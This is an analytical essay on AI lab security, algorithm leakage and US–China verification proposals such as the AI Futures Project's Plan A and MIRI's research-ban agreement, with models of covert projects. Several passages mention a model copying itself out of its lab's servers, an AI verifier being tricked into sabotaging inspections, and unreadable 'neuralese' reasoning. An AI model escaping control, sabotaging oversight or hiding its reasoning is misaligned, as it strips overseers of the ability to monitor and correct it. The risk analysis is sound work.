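The chance that something leaks is the same in every column, but compartments greatly reduce how much a spy can take. With ten equal compartments, one spy takes 1 KB of the top 10 KB, the most Dean's test allows, so the lab fails the test only if spies get into two or more compartments. For 100 people, the chance of that is about 8%, still above the 5% that SSL5 permits. This counts only spies, not hackers or customers who distill the product.

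Dean's forecast reaches zero compromised staff in December 2027 by assuming that the last spy is removed when the access list shrinks from 200 people to 100. At his own rate of compromise, a group of 100 has a 61% chance of having no compromised member. So his outcome is plausible, but a lab in that position couldn't be 95% sure of it without some way to detect spies.

### The forecast compared with events

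The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It did not grade the security forecast. If security progressed at the same pace, SSL5 would slip from December 2027 to about May 2029. A theft or a government decision could move that date in either direction, because Dean's timetable depends on both. A mid-2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update: uplift and revenue*, moved the group's AI forecasts slightly earlier again.

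The grading also found that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, while the scenario had put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, a two-month lead multiplies effective compute by only 1.2, so an American lab would have less to lose to a domestic competitor than *AI 2027* assumed. The comparison does not measure the lead over Chinese labs, which is the main subject of Dean's forecast.

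Dean's expectation that little would change before 2027 has held up fairly well. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. Such access fits SSL2 better than SSL3. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments.

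Labs started to spend more on security before Dean's 2027 lockdown. In August a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These figures show that the companies take spying seriously, but they don't measure how many secrets the companies still lose.

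Dean forecast that the leading American lab would have 20 compromised people by December 2026, all of them helping China. The most prominent insider case of 2026 is a poor test of that forecast, because it is a single alleged case with a link to Saudi Arabia. On 13 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

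In the scenario, the lockdown begins only after China steals the weights in early 2027. Dean also left out distillation. Even a lab at SSL5 could lose much of the value of its post-training advances if rivals distill a model it sells.

### Fewer people and more agents

Dean's staff cuts are possible only because AI does most of the research. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 by March 2027. When the government demands security clearances in May, the company sidelines or fires some of its staff, which is "only somewhat costly" because the agents do so much of the work. By June, losing all the human researchers would halve the speed of research. Cutting the list from 2,000 people to 200 would slow research much more at a lab without such agents.

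Automation has so far helped less than Dean's forecast required. In its grading, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI's contribution to research speed at the end of 2025 was similar to its original estimate for the scenario's starting point. The labs may therefore keep having to choose between broad access and slower research for longer than he expected.

Each leak also gives away more when research is faster. At threefold progress a year, a month of secrets improves efficiency about 1.1-fold. In Dean's table of research speeds, OpenBrain's research in August 2027 runs 25 times as fast as it would with humans alone. A month of secrets would then improve efficiency about tenfold, provided progress had not run into limits. For the same month, the table still lists SSL3 and one compromised person among 200. In the scenario, the government catches that spy in August by wiretapping employees,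 but by then China has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for its successor.

Labs may also keep their research models to themselves, which would prevent rivals from distilling those models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. Interviewees most often gave competitive advantage as the reason, and six raised security or the spread of capabilities. Others expected public release because labs need revenue and investors. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, so the group may not represent the field.

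The agents that replace the staff also need access to the secrets. An agent that designs experiments has to read the results of earlier ones, and in the scenario agents tell researchers within moments that someone tested their idea three weeks ago. But a lab can log everything an agent reads and writes, and nobody can bribe an agent or hire it away.

But the calculation for people does not apply to agents, because thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If an attacker found a way to make one copy reveal its work, the same trick would probably work on the others. A model that trained continually on the lab's own research might also store some of the lab's methods in its weights, so a thief who stole the weights would get those methods too.

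The AI agents could also leak the algorithms themselves. Dean estimates a 30% chance that OpenBrain's best model could copy itself out of the company's servers in December 2027, the same month his table shows SSL5. The two figures are compatible only because his security levels cover attacks by people and governments, not escapes by the model. An escaped model would take whatever it had learned about how OpenBrain built it.

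An AI assistant can also make a human insider more effective. According to the court filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An insider could ask the same kind of tool which training methods had worked best in the past month. Dean's test assumes that someone can rank a month's information by usefulness, and a good AI assistant could do that for an insider in a few minutes.

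## Four options for algorithms in a US–China agreement

Fifteen months after Dean's forecast about how a lab could hide its algorithms, the same organisation, AI Futures Project, recommended that labs publish them. Its *AI 2040* (2026) presents a proposal called Plan A as a story about what governments ought to do. In the story, without a deal, AI companies would have built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task) in 2030. The American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) reported that the group wants to slow research, force labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. New American data centres would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada, each within easy reach of the other country's forces. If the deal collapsed, each side could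 destroy its own machines before the other seized them.

Inspectors can find and count machines. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a scientific advisory brief, names computing power as one of the most promising things to check in an AI agreement. Algorithms can't be counted this way, so the two governments would have to decide separately what to do about them. The AI Futures Project compares four options in a supplement on transparency. All four must let each government see how the other uses its chips without having to trust it, keep model weights safe from theft by states, and let customers still use the best models.

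### What each option publishes and hides

The group favours total research transparency. Companies would train models and run experiments in research data centres, which they would still own, and serve customers from separate ones that run only approved models. The research centres would sort their information into three stores:

- A sealed store would hold the weights, some of the training data and some of the settings. No human could read it.
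- An internal store would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' chains of thought.
- A public store would record everything that enters or leaves the centre. Anyone could ask for an item from the internal store, and it would then become public.

Anyone could also buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on the same terms as a company's own researchers. American and Chinese auditors would check that the companies' logs were complete.

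To protect the weights, the group would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day, and auction the capacity. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take a hundredth of a second to send. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per parameter, would take about eight days if a thief had the whole channel. The limit alone wouldn't stop someone patient. It would help mainly because the thief would have to outbid everyone else and hide the file in traffic that the whole world could inspect.

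Under filtered transparency, researchers and their computers would work inside a guarded boundary with auditors from both countries. Three things could leave: finished weights bound for the customer data centres, reports that both governments had approved and perhaps censored, and the researchers themselves, who would periodically go home. The group expects most of the algorithms that leak to leave with the researchers.

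Algorithmic security closes that route by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication. Even auditors' reports would stop, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in the wording. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors completely, since the auditors could explain almost nothing of what they saw. One member of the group describes the auditors' output as a periodic one-bit signal, which presumably means "all is well" or "something is wrong".

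The last option is to halt all AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors would check declared chips and visit sites, and neither government would need to see the other's code. In the story, this halt lasts about six months in 2029. A lasting halt belongs to a different plan, which the group calls Plan S, for shutting development down instead of slowing it.

| Option | What the public gets | Who checks compliance | New training runs? | SL5 secrecy for algorithms? | Group's guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
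|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and experiments | American and Chinese auditors, plus anyone who reads the logs | Yes | No | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Censored reports | American and Chinese auditors inside the boundary | Yes | Partly | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Use of the finished models | Auditors who live on site and cannot report details | Yes | Maybe | 14% |
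| Complete halt | Use of existing models | Inspectors who count and visit chips | No | Not applicable | None given |

### How much would stay secret

The group guesses that 86% of algorithmic progress would stay secret under algorithmic security, 53% under filtered transparency and 33% under total transparency. A third would stay secret even with nearly all research public because the group counts better data as algorithmic progress. Huge datasets, large libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and methods tuned to particular chips are harder to pass on than a new architecture or a better training algorithm, and much of the data would be kept in the sealed store.

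The group calls these figures very rough, says its members are not security experts, and asks for forecasts that specify a period. The period matters a lot because an advance that stays secret for two years and then leaks counts as secret in a two-year forecast but as leaked in a ten-year one.

One member of the group extended the figures to total progress, assuming that algorithms and data contribute half of it and larger training runs the other half. A rival would get the half from larger training runs only by stealing weights, and he thinks it would steal 10% of them under total transparency, 1% under filtered transparency and 0.1% under algorithmic security. A covert project could then use 38%, 24% or 7% of all progress. His table labels the 67%, 47% and 14% as shares successfully defended, but his totals follow only if they are the shares that leak.

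He also guessed how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world: 90% under total transparency, 40% under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security. By these guesses, filtered transparency is the worst trade-off. Moving to it from total transparency prevents 20 percentage points of algorithmic leakage but loses 50 points of scrutiny, while moving on to algorithmic security prevents another 33 points of leakage and loses only 40 points of scrutiny. A government worried enough about leaks to take the first step should take the second, unless it can't confine its best researchers for years. That is a real possibility, since Los Alamos confined its researchers only loosely and in wartime.

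All three options that allow training runs also keep the results on sale, so rivals could still distil the models.

### Why the group accepts leakage

RAND thinks that protecting algorithms is harder than protecting weights but not intractable. The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic and calls SL5 secrecy for algorithms incredibly difficult. It would rather limit the number of new secrets by having regulators hold back algorithmic progress and let models improve mainly through larger training runs. One member of the group says in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects.

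The group also fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under Plan A, governments would have to decide which training methods are too dangerous, relying on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe to build or use. If the methods are secret, officials can get advice only from the companies they regulate, whose staff have an obvious conflict of interest. Letting rival companies inspect one another's work would help, since each has a reason to report the others' recklessness, but they would share a bias against industry-wide rules. Making the methods public would let any academic look for flaws in a safety case.

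Its other main argument is that openness gives companies less reason to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, because people can then check what a model is planning. But each company has a reason to study "neuralese", reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, in case it works better and a competitor gets there first. If everyone could see everyone's research, a company could confirm that no competitor was working on neuralese, and it would gain little from going first because the others could copy the result.

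This argument about incentives is the weaker of the two. In the discussion of the plan's launch, hosted by the AI Futures Project, one commenter objected that the first company to use a method still profits from it. Another described a podcast on which Romeo Dean heard the argument that a duty to publish might speed research up, because publishing attracts researchers, who like credit for their work. Dean found this convincing and agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation rather than transparency. Openness would also reduce the reward for safety research, because competitors could use that too, so the group proposes large subsidies to make up for it. It also accepts that some companies might avoid safety tests whose results would embarrass them.

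One member estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force a response. Another estimates about a 50% chance that a slowdown deal breaks down or degrades seriously within ten years. If those guesses are anywhere near right, it makes sense to accept more leakage in return for an agreement that governments and the public can understand and defend.

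### What partial access looks like in practice

The best evidence about filtered transparency comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about their systems for a METR report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but not for a detailed description of the training process. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could censor anything.

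For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. New considerations came up as soon as they could talk to a wider circle. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences from the inside and had to hide how it was going in meetings with his own manager. A friend of Cotra's compared the questionnaire to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

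Cotra concludes that total transparency would make regulation radically simpler, because outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance which facts will matter. But she thinks it would be very hard to achieve. The American government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property, and it would give up much of its own lead over China. She expects governments will have to settle for third-party auditing, which is METR's own business, and thinks it can achieve a lot, especially with evaluators who work inside the companies.

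Filtered transparency could probably achieve more than METR's experience suggests, because the companies took part voluntarily and chose what to withhold. Auditors with legal powers could insist on seeing the training process. But they would still be a small group unable to discuss its doubts with outside experts, as METR's team was for months.

### Who decides what to ban

Detecting a dangerous method helps only if governments can then agree to stop it. An essay titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A has detailed rules for exposing research and for destroying computers, but hardly any for settling disputes that arise between those two steps. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other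 until China agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

The critic replies that an international agreement is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system tries to do. A threat to destroy computers also works less well than a nuclear threat, because radar shows whether a country has launched its missiles, while experts would disagree about whether a training method was dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answers that his colleagues debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case.

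A slow procedure does more damage to controls on algorithms than to controls on chips, even if Kokotajlo is right about the comparison with today. A government can still switch chips off after a long argument, but it can't make people forget a published method. One commenter on the launch imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that happens to make its model smarter. In this scenario, an American regulator with 200 staff is busy with other complaints, and European and American companies have copied the technique by the time it raises the matter. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold and preferred to control the machines.

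The critic also questions the story's assumption that China signs because it fears being left behind. China might not fear that when it is about eight months behind and leads in many other industries. Kokotajlo answered that if China were catching up, America would have more reason to want a deal. Either way, total transparency would help the follower more than the leader. That would give China a reason to sign that the other options lack, but it would make the agreement harder to win support for in Washington.

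### Whether published advances arm violators

If labs publish every advance, a government that cheats gets them too, and the group assumes that public algorithms would leak entirely to covert projects. What a covert project could do with them depends on its compute and on how much progress the agreement allows. But a commenter on the launch raised a risk that exists even without a secret data centre. Anyone can already download strong open models, and newly published techniques might make those models dangerous. Romeo Dean's concession about regulation does not address this risk. Neither does limiting compute, because improving an existing model can be cheap, as with DeepSeek's extra training for R1, which cost $294,000. Regulators could prevent this only by stopping the research before it produced the technique.

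Another commenter had the same worry but proposed the opposite policy. He wanted governments to treat advanced AI research as they treat nuclear weapons design, with security clearances, prison for disclosure, and Chinese officials stationed in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone else objected that two governments that both knew a very efficient method could each run it in secret, and that they are the parties most able to build a covert project. Keeping algorithms from the public protects the agreement against terrorists and smaller countries, but not against the two countries that signed it. A member of the AI Futures Project added that limits on what researchers may tell one another would damage public understanding of the risks, though he was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

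Publication is also irreversible, as another commenter noted, whereas a government that starts with secrecy can publish later. This is a good reason to begin with the halt or with filtered transparency while the two sides test their inspections. Plan A does begin with a halt, but it lasts only about six months.

### Checking secret research without exposing it

Secrecy is much harder to maintain under an agreement that regulates algorithms than under one that limits only compute. An inspector can count chips, or measure how long they run, without learning how a lab trains its models. But to confirm that the lab isn't using a forbidden method, somebody has to look at its methods, and that person could leak them.

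Aaron Scher of MIRI suggests that an AI system could read all of a lab's code and experiment logs and report to human inspectors only the findings that bear on compliance (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). This would protect the lab's secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the review ran every time and covered the right code, that nobody had tricked the AI system, and that the system was not sabotaging the inspection.

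Inspectors could also look for unexplained gains in ability, another of Scher's suggestions. Suppose a lab declares a training run with 10,000 chips and the model performs as well as one that used to need 30,000. The lab must have made its training about three times as efficient, and inspectors could ask how. The test requires only the finished model and the amount of compute. But estimates of algorithmic progress already differ by a factor of several, so inspectors would notice only a large secret advance. A lab could also hide the advance by training the declared model with its old methods.

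*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025), an Oxford report, expects that near-term research and policy changes could reduce both the cost of checking an agreement and the security worries that come with it. For now, the objection seems sound, since nobody has shown that a government can verify limits on a rival's algorithms without learning something about them. Total transparency avoids this problem because both countries give up their secrets, while a halt on large-scale research avoids most of it at the expense of algorithmic progress.

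### MIRI's proposal to restrict the research itself

MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed a much stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. Like the AI Futures Project's fourth option, the plan would limit compute. It would also ban some research, including work on better algorithms for frontier AI and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to train a model across many scattered sites.

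The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. It also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits show why MIRI doesn't think controlling compute is enough. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the ban's threshold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a legal run at the threshold would match R1 after about 15 months. If they improved 16-fold a year, it would take about six months. A run at the lower limit, which nobody would monitor, would need a 400-fold improvement, which would take about five and a half years at the slower rate or a little over two at the faster one. The calculation assumes that new methods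 work equally well on small runs, which many don't.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They also see no use in a partial halt. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China stopped without making others comply.

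MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about how to use the time gained from an agreement. Plan A would allow somewhat better models to be built, because its designers want those models to help with safety research, and because they expect the deal to fail eventually and don't want to waste it. MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to make such models safe. A reader who shares this doubt should prefer the ban, even though it is harder to police. The AI Futures Project itself says that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

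### What policing ideas would take

The main obstacle to a research ban is that much algorithmic research needs few chips. Scher cites a MIRI study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, and the draft agreement allows up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Inspectors who monitored only chips would therefore miss a large part of the banned research.

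Two facts make enforcement easier. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need larger clusters to test them, and larger clusters are easier to detect. Second, few people can do this work. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable. Governments have monitored groups of that size before.

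He lists 28 possible measures for three kinds of violator: secret state projects, known companies, and lone or ideologically motivated researchers.

- **Finding secret projects.** Governments could pay and protect whistleblowers. An American scheme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Spies, interviews, undercover stings and international search warrants would add to this. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member state demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no state has ever used the right.
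- **Watching known companies.** Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at every power plant since 1978. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication, and inspectors could oversee monitoring software on their computers.
- **Checking declared chips.** Inspectors could examine training runs for new methods, look for research requests sent to AI models, or restrict chips to running approved models.

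Some of these measures are weak. For example, scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening, and Scher suggests them only as a source of leads. A ban on research would also be very intrusive, because the state would have to monitor what people think about and tell one another. Under Plan A, the state would monitor data centres, and the group rejects surveillance of researchers. A ban would also need a definition of the forbidden ideas, which Scher deliberately leaves open. Secrecy about which work is forbidden can also reveal information, as when Soviet physicists noticed that names were missing from American journals.

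A ban could work without catching everyone, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If algorithmic progress fell to 10% of its previous rate, the top of his range, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.12-fold, and a legal training run would need almost 13 years, not 15 months, to match R1. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could pursue the most promising ideas first and might include staff of a well-funded state project, whom the law wouldn't deter.

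AI systems that do research would make all of this harder because they are easy to copy and the copies are much harder to find than people, especially if the model can run on a home computer. They would also make it easier because the state can monitor an AI system's every step with far fewer legal and moral objections than if it did the same to a person.

Another option is to restrict compute more severely and leave algorithmic research unpoliced. One person who worked on *AI 2040* for months prefers this variant of Plan A and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A commenter would go further and destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. If everyone else had stopped, ten years of private work on algorithms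 could make those chips 10 to 100 times as effective.

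## What leaked algorithms would give a covert project

A hidden project can use a leaked algorithm only on the chips it has. Under Plan A, the two governments would track down almost every AI chip and move it to data centres that the other side can inspect. The value of a leak therefore depends first on how many chips they would miss.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises the search in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most AI chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so a government could hardly hide them. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. New chips would be easier to control, because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. The AI Futures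 Project estimates that the two governments could find all but 1.5% of existing chips.

It isn't clear what the 1.5% is a share of, because Alexander applies it both to existing chips in general and to China's chips alone. The group itself estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could get 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That makes 1.5% of the world's chips close to a worst case. In the branch of the story that includes a covert project, the AI Futures Project gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match its mixture of chips), or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

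Smuggling is a good reason to distrust the customer records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. Nearly 300,000 appear in indictments and press investigations alone.

Sales records often lead only to a middleman. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth only $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s. C4ADS also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. An inspector with Nvidia's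 sales records would learn that Megaspeed bought the chips, but not necessarily where they are now.

The 1.5% is hard to believe if it refers to China's chips, since a third of those arrived through channels designed to leave no record. It is much more plausible if it refers to the world's chips, because the 660,000 smuggled chips would be only 0.3% of the stock the group expects in 2029. Many of them are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres that inspectors would visit anyway. But the group's range is based on China having only one year to prepare, and a government that expected an agreement could start earlier.

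### The lead in effective compute

A simple model shows how leaked algorithms and hidden chips combine. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the declared projects together have K times as much compute as the covert project, and both sides have the same algorithms on the day of the agreement. The declared labs then improve theirs G-fold, and a share f of that gain leaks. Since the leaked share is measured on a log scale, the covert project's algorithms improve G^f-fold, and the declared lead in effective compute is

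$$\text{lead} = \frac{K \times G}{G^{f}} = K \times G^{1-f}$$

If inspectors find 98.5% of the chips, the ratio of found to missed chips, K, is 98.5/1.5, or about 66. Three years of research at the usual threefold a year gives an algorithmic gain, G, of 27. The lead over the covert project is then about 66-fold if all of that gain leaks, 340-fold if half leaks and 1,770-fold if none does. Even complete leakage leaves the covert project far behind, because leaks give it no extra chips.

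These leads translate into smaller differences in ability. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If they are right, the covert project would make about 1.9 times as many errors as the declared labs if everything leaked, 2.5 times as many if half leaked and 3.2 times as many if nothing did. If the best declared model failed at a task 1% of the time, the covert one would fail about 2% to 3% of the time.

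How much compute a covert project would need depends on its goal, since a small developer can catch up on a task with a maximum score but may never catch up on an open-ended one. A project that wanted help with one dangerous task, such as breaking into a particular kind of software, could manage with a small share of the world's compute, but one that wanted to overtake the declared labs would need far more.

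### When declared training stops at a cap

Under normal competition, leaks alone do not let a small developer overtake a large one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Suppose one developer has 1,000 chips, another has 66,000, and both learn a method that triples efficiency. The first can now train a model that used to need 3,000 chips, and the second can train one that would have needed 198,000, which nobody could build before. New abilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the developer with the most compute, and others have some time to prepare before those abilities spread.

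An agreement that caps training changes this. The declared labs give up the performance effect, because they may not use a better method to build a more capable model, while the covert project still benefits from the access effect. Suppose the agreement freezes declared training at the effective compute of the day it takes effect, but research on algorithms continues at threefold a year. The covert project reaches the cap when its leaked gains make up for its shortage of chips:

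$$3^{f t} = K \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln K}{f \ln 3}$$

With K at 66, that takes about 3.8 years if everything leaks and 7.6 years if half does. The table also uses the AI Futures Project's guesses about how much would leak under its options for handling algorithms. The last column is for a covert project that also improves its own algorithms tenfold every ten years.

| Leaked share | Corresponds to | Declared lead after three years without a cap | Years to reach the cap from leaks alone | Years to reach the cap with its own research |
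|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everything leaks | 66 times | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 67% | Total research transparency | 195 times | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 50% | Close to filtered transparency (47%) | 340 times | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 14% | Algorithmic security | 1,120 times | 27 | 11 |
| 0% | Nothing leaks | 1,770 times | Never | 18 |

Finding more chips has a limited effect. If inspectors missed 0.5% of the chips instead of 1.5%, K would triple, which would delay the covert project by one year if everything leaked. Halving the share of algorithmic progress that leaks would double the time the project needs, however many chips it has. If each leak also took six months to reach the project, that would add another six months.

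The delay helps mainly by giving investigators more time. If they had a 20% chance each year of finding the project, they would find it before it reached the cap 57% of the time with full leakage and 82% of the time with half leakage. One member of the AI Futures Project expects that investigators would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips. He thinks that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring methods that protect secrets would make the two governments very confident that none existed.

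### Assumptions that favour the declared labs

The covert project would also do its own research. The group guessed that ten years of private work might make a smaller project's chips 10 to 100 times as effective, and the table uses the lower end of that range. At the upper end, a project that received no leaks would reach the cap in about nine years. The last column may be slightly pessimistic where the leaked share is high, since some of the project's discoveries would duplicate what it had already learned from leaks. On the other hand, a ban binds only the declared labs, and the group gave no answer when asked what would stop a secret project from recreating the methods that everyone else had given up.

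A covert project could also buy access to the declared models, since Plan A keeps the best ones on sale. If distilling them cut the compute it needed by a factor of four, it would reach the cap about 1.3 years sooner with full leakage. Training for a year instead of three months could give it another factor of four, because a training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run.

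The figure of 66 also compares one covert project with every declared chip in the world, but no declared lab has them all. In the group's scenario, about half of the world's AI compute goes to research and development. If ten labs shared that half equally, each would have only 3.3 times as much compute as a covert project with 1.5% of the chips. The covert project could then match one lab's largest possible training run after about a year of full leakage. With the group's smaller estimate of 500,000 hidden chips, each lab would have 20 times as much compute as the covert project, and matching that run would take 2.7 years.

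Sharing algorithms doesn't solve this problem, because labs can all use the same method at once, but not the same chips. Governments could let the labs pool their chips for the largest runs, but the AI Futures Project wants power spread over more companies and countries. Dividing the declared compute among more labs brings each lab's share closer to the covert project's compute.

### Why the group expects it to take a decade or more

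The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would need much longer than 3.8 years. Alexander reports an estimate of more than a decade before hidden compute could lead to a decisive advantage, and the scenario dates a successful covert project to about 2043 or 2044. One reader found this baffling. The pause takes full effect in 2030, only about a year before the labs would otherwise have built superintelligence, and the plan makes nearly all the algorithms public, so the reader didn't see why the last year of work would take more than ten years.

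The group replies that a covert project would be short of chips. A declared project would do that last year of work with a large part of the world's compute, while the covert project would have perhaps a two-hundredth of the compute the labs use for research. The group also plans to slow algorithmic progress deliberately, so there would be less to leak.

The simple model can reproduce dates like these. Suppose K is 200 and the dangerous level is one year of normal progress above the cap, or 15 times the effective compute (fivefold from more chips and threefold from better algorithms). If all algorithmic progress leaks and algorithms improve threefold a year, the covert project needs about 7.3 years to reach that level. If regulation halved the rate of algorithmic progress on a log scale, it would need about 14.6 years, which from 2030 gives the mid-2040s. This match is weak evidence, because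 the inputs could easily be different. At the 16-fold catch-up rate that MIRI estimated, with no slowdown, the project would reach the dangerous level by about 2033.

The speed of research therefore matters more than any other assumption in the model. In the basic case with K at 66, halving the rate of progress doubles the time to the cap from 3.8 to 7.6 years, even if everything leaks. At a tenth of the rate, the top of Scher's range for a research ban, reaching the cap takes 38 years. A critic of Plan A doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. If he is right, the plan needs nearly all the slowdown that regulators could achieve.

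One member of the group says that covert projects are much more worrying if the agreement starts when AI is already speeding up its own development. A covert project would then need less progress to reach the dangerous level and would start with better tools for making that progress. He thinks starting a year before AI can automate coding would leave enough room, and starting earlier would leave more.

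The covert project's hardware would also wear out. A commenter on the plan's launch understood that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and replacements would be hard to get if auditors watched the factories. If the project lost half of its compute every five years, then with full leakage it would reach the cap after 4.4 years instead of 3.8, and with half leakage after 10 years instead of 7.6. If leaks were slow enough, the chips would fail faster than the algorithms improved. The operator might make the chips last much longer by running them less hard, but training would be slower.

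### Advances that need a lot of compute

The formula also treats every advance as equally useful to everyone, but some help much more, or only, when a lab has very large compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this while trying to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that others had estimated for the decade to 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they knew only from other papers accounted for less than another tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold.

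They then trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with model size, while many other innovations helped by about the same factor at every scale. When they extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. A small developer that adopted the same published methods gained far less.

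Scaling laws show why. Suppose a model's error falls as aC^(−α) under the old method and as bC^(−β) under the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. The new method's efficiency gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase its compute to get the same result with the old method:

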